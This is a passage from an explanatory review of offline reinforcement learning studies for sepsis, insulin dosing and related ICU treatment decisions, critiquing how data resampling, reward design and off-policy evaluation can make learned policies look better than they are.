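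Frost and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur in insulin treatment. From MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care database, they selected 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions and looked for clear responses by clinicians. In 39,342 cases, clinicians increased insulin after glucose above 180 milligrams per decilitre, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, clinicians reduced or stopped insulin after glucose below 70, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The shifted pairing reversed more than 70% of these pairs. The proportion was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones.

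These figures are close to what one would expect from the delays alone. If high readings occur at random times within a window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same window 77% of the time for one-hour windows and 94% of the time for four-hour windows. Taking the state and action from the same window would introduce look-ahead bias into these pairs, so changing the pairing replaces one error with another unless the window is shorter than the clinicians' usual response time. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate insulin adjustments into a single action.

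### From resampled records to simulated patients

Counting reversed events does not measure how much harm they do, so Frost and colleagues trained policies on resampled records and ran them in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, where they could observe the actual results. They used 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training and 6 for the final test.

Frost and colleagues replaced the clinician with a policy trained online. They stopped its training at roughly 70% to 80% of its best performance, so its recorded decisions would be competent but leave room for improvement. Each insulin rate it chose lasted for a random period between 10 minutes and two hours. They made four versions of the 10 million steps. One kept the original decision times, another treated every 10 minutes as a new decision even when the rate had not changed, and the other two used two-hour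 and four-hour windows. They trained a behavioural clone, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on each version, with 50 runs for each combination.

For the version with the original times, they used a *semi-Markov* method, which accounts for how long each decision lasts. If an insulin rate stays in force for Δt steps, the target for Q is

r + γ^Δt · V(s′)

where r is the discounted sum of rewards over that period. With γ at 0.99 and 10-minute steps, the value of the next state counts for 99% after a 10-minute decision and 89% after a two-hour one. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already proposed this approach as an alternative to reshaping irregular data into equal steps.

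Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original times. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, with returns up to 60% lower than with the original data. Two-hour windows gave results in between, but still no improvement over the clinician. With a decision every 10 minutes, only implicit Q-learning did better than the clinician, and the gains were modest. The behavioural clones trained on windows did worst by one clinical measure, as nearly all their test runs ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600. Clones don't choose actions by estimated value, so overestimation can't explain their failures, and conservative training can't fully prevent this kind of error.

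Fitted Q evaluation did not reveal the failure. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the returns they achieved in the simulator. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for the Q-learning policies trained on the original times or the 10-minute decisions. Frost and colleagues had fitted each evaluation model to the same processed dataset that trained the policy, so any dose that the windows made look beneficial in training would also look beneficial in evaluation. The final estimates used the starting states of the six unseen patients, but this did not correct what the evaluation model had learned about the effects of treatment.

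Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, proposed three mechanisms for the loss:

1. Windows create histories that never happened. In one simulated record, a meal came first and a sharp rise in insulin followed. After two-hour binning, the insulin appeared to rise before the meal. Binning also replaced brief peaks in insulin with gradual changes, so the learner credited those gradual changes with effects that the peaks had caused.
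2. Resampling teaches the policy to expect the wrong interval between decisions. A policy that expects to adjust insulin every 10 minutes may choose a high rate for a short correction. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient gets 12 times as much insulin as intended.
3. More decisions create more chances for error. Treating a two-hour infusion as twelve separate choices gives the policy twelve chances to stray outside the data.

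The policies still performed worse with the 10-minute data, which contain no averages and no reversed events. This gives some support to the second and third mechanisms. The policies also performed worse when the simulator allowed a decision every 10 minutes, which the second mechanism cannot explain. But the experiments did not measure the mechanisms separately.

Some of the loss may also come from the design of the comparison. Frost and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in every version. A reward one day ahead therefore kept about 24% of its weight with 10-minute steps and 94% with four-hour steps, so the policies were trained toward somewhat different goals. The simulator also required a decision either every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, so it never tested the four-hour policies at four-hour intervals. That mismatch is realistic for a ward where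 staff act whenever they need to, but a hospital that used a policy strictly every four hours might see a smaller loss.

Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. They also note that real records contain many more measurements, some of which could compensate for the lost detail. The 60% figure therefore does not predict the loss in a hospital. The more general result, that a policy can fail badly while an evaluation on similarly processed data predicts success, does not depend on the exact size of the loss.

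### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter steps might solve much of the problem, because they keep more of the original order and shorten the delay that the shifted pairing adds. Sun and Tang tested this on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They used the same patients and the same learning method, batch-constrained Q-learning, for every step length, and defined fluid doses per hour so that the 25 actions kept the same meaning.

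Predictions of patients' next measurements were more accurate with shorter time steps, partly because the near future is easier to predict. Their mean squared error was 0.23 with one-hour steps and 0.44 with eight-hour steps. The model that predicted clinicians' choices was instead most accurate with four-hour steps and less accurate with one-hour or eight-hour steps, when its accuracy was averaged equally over the 25 actions.

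Shorter steps make evaluation harder because importance sampling multiplies one ratio for every decision. An 80-hour record contains 10 decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps. If each ratio is independently 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the effective sample size falls to about 68% of the number of patients after 10 decisions and about 4% after 80. Real decisions are not independent, since continuing an infusion for eight hours is not really eight separate choices, but the calculation shows how small disagreements compound.

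Sun and Tang evaluated every policy at all four step lengths, because scoring each policy only on its own data would have changed the test as well as the policy. When the policy's step was longer than the data's, they repeated its action to fill the interval. When it was shorter, they assumed its first action continued to the end of the data's step. The table gives the estimated survival percentage, with the effective sample size in brackets, for policies that used a fixed nearest-neighbour model of the clinicians. The clinicians' own figure was 94.1%.

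| Policy's step | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results, but the evidence that these steps lead to better treatment is weak. The highest estimate in the table is for a four-hour policy, and it has the smallest effective sample size. On one-hour data, the 95% intervals for the one-hour policy (93.5 to 97.9) and the eight-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap heavily. When Sun and Tang replaced the nearest-neighbour model with a neural network during training, the pattern changed, and 9 of the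 16 policies fell below the minimum effective sample size.

The test with longer steps is also unfair to the shorter-step policies. Their main advantage is that they can respond to a change within the hour, but eight-hour data contain no hourly states, so the test repeats their first action for eight hours. One-hour data preserve this advantage but give an effective sample size of about 50 from roughly 2,750 test stays. No step length in the study allowed both a quick response and a precise estimate.

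Sun and Tang also kept only stays that lasted long enough to appear at every step length, which excluded patients who died or left within eight hours. Rapid decisions may matter most for some of those patients.

### Checking a study's timeline

A reader can find many of these errors from a paper's methods section, or from its code if the methods are vague.

- Take one row of the data and find the latest measurement in the state and the earliest treatment in the action. If the measurement can come later, the state may contain the treatment's effect. Laboratory tests need particular care, because a sample taken at 08:00 may not have a result until 09:30, and the clinician could not have used it before then.
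- Compare the step length with the time clinicians take to respond. Where the median response takes 14 minutes, even one-hour windows will put most readings and responses together.
- Look at how the researchers filled gaps. Any method that uses the next reading, including a straight line between two readings, passes information backwards in time.
- See whether they moved the boundaries. Starting the four-hour windows at 10:00 instead of 08:00 changes nothing about the patients, so a policy whose recommendations change substantially is responding to the processing.
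- Check that at least one evaluation used the original timestamps. Researchers can replay each record in order, show the policy only what was available at each moment, and compare its recommendations with those it gave on the processed data. The replay cannot show how patients would have fared, but it can reveal a policy that recommends a drug only after the drug has worked.
- Compare the interval between decisions in training with the interval in use. If a nurse will consult the policy whenever a patient gets worse, a test with one decision every four hours does not represent that use.

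## What did the attempts to learn sepsis treatment show?

These problems combine in research on sepsis. Since 2018, several teams have learned treatment policies from intensive care records and estimated that the policies would do better than clinicians. Other researchers then reran the code, changed the design or looked at individual recommendations, and found that the policies often depended on a handful of patients or on design choices that could reasonably have been different.

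### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, but they don't know how much fluid a particular patient needs, when to start a vasopressor, or how to balance the two. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and four co-authors published a policy for these decisions, the AI Clinician, in *Nature Medicine*. They trained it on MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and then evaluated it on eRI, a database from the equipment maker Philips that covers over 3.3 million patients.

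Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the policy from its published code and described its design in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020). Each record covers up to 20 four-hour steps around the onset of sepsis. At each step, a clustering program assigns the patient to one of 750 states based on 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and ventilator settings. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end, and is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

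Komorowski's team counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state under each action. They used these counts to build a simulated intensive care unit, made up of 25 tables with 750 × 750 transition probabilities each. To keep out untested treatments, they removed from each state any action with fewer than five examples there. The team then used policy iteration to find the actions with the highest expected return in the simulation. They repeated the whole process 500 times and kept the policy with the highest value according to weighted importance sampling.

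The chosen policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own treatment. It recommended vasopressors for more patients, usually at low doses, and it recommended less fluid. Komorowski's team concluded that the policy's choices were better on average than those of clinicians. The evidence came entirely from past records, and they wrote that the policy would need prospective testing in clinical trials.

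### The critique and the reply

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) began with an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 runs. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that weighted importance sampling overrates the no-drug policy because it counts only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

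This shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-treatment policy, but that answers only half of the objection. The estimator scores every policy on the patients whose treatment matched it, and those patients may have had better prospects for other reasons. The reply does not describe the matching patients or give an effective sample size.

The policy learned from the transition tables, and importance sampling affected only the choice among the 500 candidates. Jeter and colleagues therefore misdescribed the method when they went further and argued that the policy had learned to avoid treating very sick patients so that their deaths would not count against it. However, choosing the candidate with the highest estimate can still favour a policy that matches the treatment given to few of the patients who died.

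The critics also tried to reproduce the work before the code was available. They trained their version on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. They presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied convincingly that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They also pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances.

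Jeter and colleagues wanted intermediate rewards for keeping blood pressure up, since a policy that considers only survival might give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended their reward well, answering that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments which improve a short-term measurement can worsen survival. They conceded that their four-hour steps, which can hide a fall in pressure and the response to it, were "quite coarse".

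The two sides also disagreed about whether the simulated intensive care unit resembled the real one. Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million simulated stays under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. These averages match closely under the treatment clinicians already gave, but they are weak evidence of how patients would respond to the treatments the new policy prefers.

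Another dispute was about the plots of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled when patients received much less fluid than the policy recommended. In eRI, mortality was not visibly different when patients received up to 1.2 litres less than recommended. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to the smaller MIMIC-III test set, which had 3,417 patients compared with 80,257 in eRI. They also acknowledged that the plots averaged each patient's doses, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement. They published new plots without this flaw. But sicker patients receive larger doses, so neither version can show that following the policy saves lives.

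Finally, the reply addressed a danger that Jeter and colleagues had not raised directly, that the policy might favor rare actions with high but noisy value estimates. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, and Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy does not suggest treatments that clinicians almost never used. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less. The minimum of five examples is also a weak safeguard, because five patients can easily all do well by chance.

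Komorowski and colleagues' general answer was that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. This answers the criticism that they were proposing to treat patients with an unsafe tool, but it doesn't support the original paper's claim that the policy's treatments were better on average. That claim depends on the quality of the model and the evaluation.

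### Rare doses and early discharges

Ji and colleagues tested the model more directly. They looked for states where the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment, and for patients whose predicted outcome was much better than their actual outcome. For one patient of each kind, they simulated five courses of treatment under the policy and compared them with the medical notes.

The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors, and X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy recommended restarting both treatments, which could have worsened the fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them.

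Her state appeared 632 times in the training data. Clinicians most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. The policy's recommendation, 848 millilitres of fluid with a moderate dose of vasopressor, came from just six cases in which clinicians had chosen that treatment, and all six patients survived. If their true chance of survival had been 92%, the same as with the common treatment, all six would still have survived about 60% of the time, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer the rarer treatment.

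The policy often recommended treatments that clinicians had rarely chosen for patients in the same state. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the recommended action least often. On average, each of these states had 6.4 examples of the recommended action and 154.5 of the clinicians' usual choice. In 99 of the states, the usual choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of these and a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for 26.2% of the steps in the training data, so the problem would arise more often than one would expect from the reply's count of states.

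The second patient had advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, although the policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors and could not treat the tumour.

Some of this optimism came from how the original team ended the records. Many patients were still in intensive care at step 20, where the data stop. The processing added a final step that moved each of them straight to "alive after 90 days" or "dead after 90 days". The model's predictions don't depend on which step a patient has reached, so these artificial endings are spread over the whole stay. If a state appears 100 times, ten of them at step 20, the model will predict a 10% chance that the stay ends whenever a patient enters that state, even if nobody ever left intensive care from it. As a result, too many simulated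 stays were short. Komorowski and colleagues had reported a match in average length, but that did not reveal the error in the spread of lengths.

The model also predicted discharge for patients who were still receiving vasopressors. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge. In the training data, 4.9% of the stays that ended in discharge and survival had a vasopressor dose in the last step. In simulations under the learned policy, 52.8% did, and 31.2% had a large dose. Ji and colleagues suspect that the four-hour steps contributed. Each step is recorded with its highest dose, so a patient who briefly needed the drug and then recovered looks like one who left while taking it. The policy then gives vasopressors as a way to reach discharge.

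The two patients were chosen because the predictions looked suspicious, so those cases don't show how often the policy is wrong. But the figures for all the training data don't depend on that choice, and they come from the original team's code.

### Changing one design choice at a time

Komorowski's team made many choices that others might have made differently, such as the length of a step and the form of the reward. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much such choices matter. They used a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, on data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They started with a design that combined features of earlier papers and changed one part at a time.

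The table gives the share of time steps at which each policy recommended no vasopressor or no fluid. LSTM and GRU are two standard kinds of neural network that summarise a patient's history, and nobody had a clinical reason to prefer either.

| | No vasopressor | No fluid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84% | 60% |
| LSTM, one-hour steps | 40% | 68% |
| GRU, one-hour steps | 23% | 61% |
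| LSTM, past doses left out of the state | 0% | under 0.1% |
| GRU, past doses left out of the state | under 1% | 0% |
| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74% | 51% |
| LSTM, four-hour steps | 29% | 32% |
| GRU, four-hour steps | 17% | 74% |

Leaving past doses out of the state had the largest effect. With either network, the policy then treated nearly everyone all the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happens because fluids and vasopressors do harm as they accumulate, so clinicians hold back when a patient has already had a lot, and such patients tend to do worse. If the state omits past doses, the only pattern left for the learner to pick up is that patients who get less treatment now have worse outcomes. All three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis that they reviewed had left out past doses.

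The other differences are harder to explain. Four-hour steps made the LSTM policy recommend fluid more often and the GRU policy recommend it less often. Five runs of the same design, trained from different random starting points, recommended no vasopressor at between 27% and 48% of steps. Their estimated values were similar, so researchers could not use them to decide which run to trust. Rewards based on long-term survival produced policies that were more aggressive and varied more between runs. Komorowski and colleagues had good clinical reasons to reward survival, but a single result at the end of a stay gives the learner less information about each dose.

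Lu and colleagues also found that their policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with low scores on SOFA, a measure of organ failure. For the sickest patients, doctors often gave the highest doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely did. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern of minimal treatment for the sickest patients in 2018.

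The algorithm had no conservative penalty, so newer methods might vary less. But *Position* (2024), a later and much larger comparison, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results changed with the evaluation measure and the way the problem was set up, and random baselines sometimes scored higher than the learned policies.

Lu and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such policies. Researchers could train many versions under different reasonable designs, keep only the recommendations most versions agree on, and then study those few treatments with standard epidemiological methods. This would filter out recommendations that depend on an arbitrary design choice, though all the versions could still share an error from the data.

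### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, a 2025 study in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou and colleagues, examined a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive noradrenaline first, and doctors may later add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. Once an hour, the policy chose only whether to start vasopressin or wait. The Bottom Line, a website about intensive care research, lists the rewards in its review, *OVISS*.

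| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure restored to 65 or more within four hours | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower noradrenaline dose over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

These numbers look sensible individually but can produce strange totals. The Bottom Line compares a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours with one who dies there after 44. Counting only survival and death, both score 24. The study also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99. If that applies to each hour, the patient who died scores slightly more, about 22.8 compared with 21.4. Rewards for improvement can also add up to nearly as much as the penalty for a death. If the program compares SOFA scores every hour, a single lasting fall earns 3 points in each of the six hours before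 it, or 18 in total.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise the same objection, that small repeated rewards can outweigh the penalty for death. A policy could then score well by improving measurements without saving more patients. They recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death too large for the other rewards to outweigh. Kalimouttou and colleagues had instead given all the smaller rewards equal weight, and the method then no longer found a policy that beat the clinicians' score. Their result therefore depended on awarding three points rather than one for a fall in SOFA, and that choice needs a better justification.

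Kalimouttou and colleagues validated their policy more extensively than most earlier work had, developing it on 3,608 patients from California hospitals and testing it on 10,845 patients from three other databases. Weighted importance sampling again gave the policy a higher estimated return than a model of the clinicians. The policy recommended starting vasopressin in more patients than clinicians did, and earlier, when patients were less ill. The typical noradrenaline dose at that point was 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when clinicians started vasopressin.

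Besides estimating the policy's return, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared deaths among patients who received vasopressin, according to whether the doctor had started it when the policy would have. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the timing agreed (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This comparison partly addresses the objection to the reward because it is based directly on deaths, and the adjustment makes it better than the unadjusted mortality plots in earlier papers.

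It still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the timing and the outcome, and the study's E-value was only 1.46. One can reproduce that figure by using the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, a common method when the outcome is frequent. A hidden cause that raised the chances of both well-timed vasopressin and survival by 46% could explain the whole result. By the same calculation, one that raised both by about 27% could make the confidence interval include no effect. Murray and colleagues note that the study lacked data on antibiotics, control of the source of infection and other vasopressors, and differences of that size in the quality of early care are plausible.

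Murray and colleagues also find the benefit larger than earlier trials would suggest. A combined analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The square-root approximation converts the OVISS result to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies inside that interval, so the two do not clearly conflict. The trials also mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when to start it.

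A learned policy should at least do better than a simple rule, but the study compared its policy with rules that were too easy to beat. These included waiting until the noradrenaline dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or until 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues propose thresholds of 0.25 micrograms or six hours, which are closer to current guidelines. If the benefit comes from earlier treatment, a fixed rule with these thresholds might do as well as the policy, and doctors could follow it without software.

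### Lower doses at higher lactate

Researchers can check a policy's recommendations without estimating its value. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) changed one measurement at a time and recorded how the recommended doses changed. Lactate tends to rise as shock gets worse, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment, so a sensible policy should treat more intensively when lactate is higher.

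Ren and Liao compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III. One was a decision transformer that imitated clinicians' doses and had access to the patient's earlier doses. The other was trained with conservative Q-learning, had no access to earlier doses, and differed in several other ways. For every test patient, they set lactate to 15 different levels and left the other measurements as recorded. As lactate rose, the imitating policy reduced treatment by about 15%, then partly reversed that reduction at the most extreme values. The Q-learning policy increased treatment by about 10%.

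Fitted Q evaluation gave no warning. It gave the imitating policy the higher value, 65.29 compared with 63.43 for the other.

Ren and Liao summarize the fall as a reduction in vasopressors, but they measured vasopressors and fluids together, so the test does not show which one fell. In another test, they measured vasopressors alone. On patients from MIMIC-IV, the imitating policy gave less vasopressor when low blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when blood pressure was low by itself.

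Ren and Liao blame end-of-life care. When doctors and families decide to stop treating a dying patient, vasopressor doses fall while lactate is high, and the records do not include the reason. A policy that imitates those records could learn to withdraw treatment from patients who might still be saved. Ren and Liao call this *toxic mimicry*. The explanation is plausible, but they did not identify the patients whose treatment was withdrawn or retrain the policy without them. They also say they followed the AI Clinician's data processing. When Ji and colleagues used the AI Clinician's code to select patients, they excluded people who died within a day of the end of their record after doctors had stopped their vasopressors. If Ren and Liao did the same, they had already removed many cases of withdrawn treatment.

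The test may have contributed to the result. It created implausible patients, whose lactate was very high but whose earlier doses suited a much lower level. Only the imitating policy received those doses as input, so the two policies were solving different problems. Ren and Liao also reported the lactate test for only one training run of each policy. Still, the test is an easy way to find recommendations that a doctor should question. Ren and Liao present it as a minimum requirement, since a policy that passes may still fail to help patients.

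Ren and Liao repeated some of the tests on MIMIC-IV without retraining, but those patients come from the same Boston hospital. Applying a policy to another kind of care is a harder test. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 study by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, which documented problems when researchers applied sepsis policies trained in intensive care to emergency care. Emergency doctors see patients earlier and with fewer test results, so many of the states a policy has to handle there may be rare in its training data.

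### Trials on patients

None of these publications reports a controlled trial in which a sepsis policy learned offline guided patients' treatment, though such a trial could exist without published results. Murray and colleagues note that OVISS, like most AI tools in critical care, has no reported prospective use. Pei and colleagues evaluated their language-model policy only on records.

*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a clinical review, nonetheless includes OVISS in its evidence that doctors might start vasopressin at lower noradrenaline doses than guidelines now recommend. A randomised trial, VASSPR, will test part of that idea. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, hospitals start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms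 of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. The result should help show whether earlier treatment is better, but the trial does not test a learned policy, so it won't show whether one could improve on a fixed threshold.

*Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 228 critical care physicians made decisions about six written cases, with AI information presented in three ways. The information moved their decisions towards the AI's advice but did not significantly affect the quality of those decisions. Physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when they saw it directly and with fewer options.

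*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV to evaluate a model that advises on sepsis treatment. It also makes separate estimates for patients with complex treatment decisions. These address Jeter and colleagues' complaint that evaluation overlooks difficult cases, but each is based on fewer patients.

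## Do offline results hold up in insulin dosing and brain stimulation?

Policies for insulin pumps and brain stimulators are easier to test than policies for sepsis, because glucose changes within hours and brain signals within seconds. Sepsis researchers can rarely check a recommendation, since each patient goes through the illness once and the result may take weeks to appear. Learned stimulation policies held up when a team at Duke University tried them on four people with Parkinson's disease in short, supervised sessions. The evidence for learned insulin doses is weaker because it comes mostly from simulated patients and old records.

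### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin from a pump enters under the skin and takes time to act. Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) point out in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* that a sensor reading taken soon after a dose therefore doesn't show its effect. Suppose glucose is 220 milligrams per decilitre after dinner, the pump gives extra insulin, and half an hour later the reading is still 215. A controller that responds only to the latest reading will give the same dose again, and the two doses together may push glucose too low during the night. Most designers therefore include some history in the state, but Viroonluecha and colleagues used only the latest reading and waited 30 to 60 minutes between decisions.

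A meal can raise glucose faster than insulin given in response can lower it, so wearers of commercial pumps are usually asked to announce their meals. Exercise can lower glucose unexpectedly even after a carefully planned dose.

Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, but too much can quickly cause confusion, seizures, coma or death. An ordinary pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. A policy that achieves good average glucose levels can therefore be unsafe if it occasionally causes severe low blood sugar.

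### The UVA/Padova simulator

The most widely used test for insulin policies is a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, which Frost and colleagues used in their resampling experiment. Its equations describe how glucose and insulin interact in a virtual patient. It also models the glucose sensor and its errors, the insulin pump, and the passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood. The controller under test reads the simulated sensor and sets the simulated pump.

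According to Viroonluecha and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. Preclinical testing comes before trials on people, so the FDA's acceptance doesn't mean that a policy with a good simulator score is safe or effective in patients. It is also unclear whether the acceptance covers copies of the simulator, and many researchers, including Viroonluecha and colleagues, use an open-source Python copy.

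The simulator also leaves things out. Viroonluecha and colleagues describe a version that generates random meals, but they mention no exercise in it and name a different simulator that does model it. Illness and stress can also change how much insulin a person needs. Beolet and colleagues objected that policies trained in a simulator learn its errors. Training on real records avoids this, but a simulator's errors can still distort the results if researchers test the policy only there.

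### An artificial pancreas learned from six people

Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, built a separate simulator for each patient. They used OhioT1DM, a public dataset with eight weeks of records from each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. Only six of the 12 had the heart-rate readings that the team needed to estimate exercise. The work had three steps:

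1. A neural network fitted six equations for glucose, insulin and exercise to each patient's records.
2. Batch-constrained Q-learning and TD3 with behaviour cloning each learned a dosing policy from the same records. The policies saw only the last five glucose values, one per hour, and received no announcements of meals or exercise.
3. The team ran each policy in the patient's fitted model, with the meals and exercise that the patient had recorded, and compared the results with the patient's own recorded glucose.

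In all six models, both policies kept glucose between 80 and 180 for more of the time than the patients had themselves, and reduced the time both above and below that range. TD3 with behaviour cloning did slightly better on time in range, but the two algorithms' returns did not differ significantly. Nobody received insulin from either policy. The comparison was also easy, because these patients managed their own pumps, and Deng and colleagues did not test the policies against the automatic controllers already on sale.

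The study provides little evidence about preventing low glucose. Only one patient had a notable low period, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the control of high glucose more strongly. Their reward also doesn't reflect that some out-of-range readings are more dangerous than others. Within the range, it penalises distance from 120, but every reading outside it scores −10, so a glucose of 185 is penalised as heavily as one of 45.

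The fitted models are another weakness. Deng and colleagues let 12 of the model's parameters change during the month, which helped it match the sensor readings. But a model this flexible can match past glucose without getting the effect of insulin right. If a patient's glucose fell because of a walk that the fitness band missed, the fitting process might attribute the fall to a temporary increase in insulin sensitivity. The model would then predict the wrong response to a different dose. The AI Clinician's simulated intensive care unit had a similar limitation. Deng and colleagues also had to assume that every patient weighed 60 kilograms, because the dataset doesn't include weight.

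Some of the improvement may come from how Deng and colleagues selected their policies. They trained each policy for 10,000 episodes and kept the version with the highest reward, apparently measured in the same fitted model that produced the final results. They did not use the eighth week of records, which is the dataset's designated test data.

### Insulin after heart surgery

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used data from far more patients in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their policy, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose each hour for the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on data from 5,228 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, using a version of conservative Q-learning that estimates the range of possible returns as well as the average. They tested it on another 920 patients from the same database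 and 649 from eICU, which collects records from 208 US hospitals.

| | Boston test patients (920) | Outside patients (649) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's estimated return (95% interval) | 0.0 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) |
| Clinicians' return (95% interval) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |
| Difference | 1.29 | 0.39 |

The result on outside patients is more trustworthy than the Boston result. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one that scored best on the Boston test patients, so those patients were no longer an independent test. The estimated gain was about 70% smaller on the outside patients. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the drop.

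Even the outside estimate has problems. It compares the policy's return, estimated by fitted Q evaluation, with the clinicians' observed return, so any error in the fitted model carries into the difference. Applying fitted Q evaluation to a copy of the clinicians' policy would have tested whether the method recovered their actual return. The outside sample was also selective, because Desman and colleagues excluded 4,838 eICU patients with unclear records of insulin or blood-pressure drugs, more than seven times the number they kept. The policy recommended similar doses for most of the excluded patients, but without reliable insulin records nobody could estimate how well it would have done.

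The reward helps explain what the policy learned. It is highest, at 0.2, for glucose between 140 and 180, and falls to −1 below 70 or above 220, with a small penalty for large doses. This target follows guidelines for critically ill patients, but a clinician who safely kept a patient at 100 would score badly, because a reading of 100 scores −0.49, slightly worse than the −0.40 for a reading of 200. When the policy and the Boston clinicians disagreed most, glucose averaged 142, and the clinicians gave 5.9 units on average while the policy recommended 1.8. Part of the estimated gain may therefore reflect a different target rather than better control.

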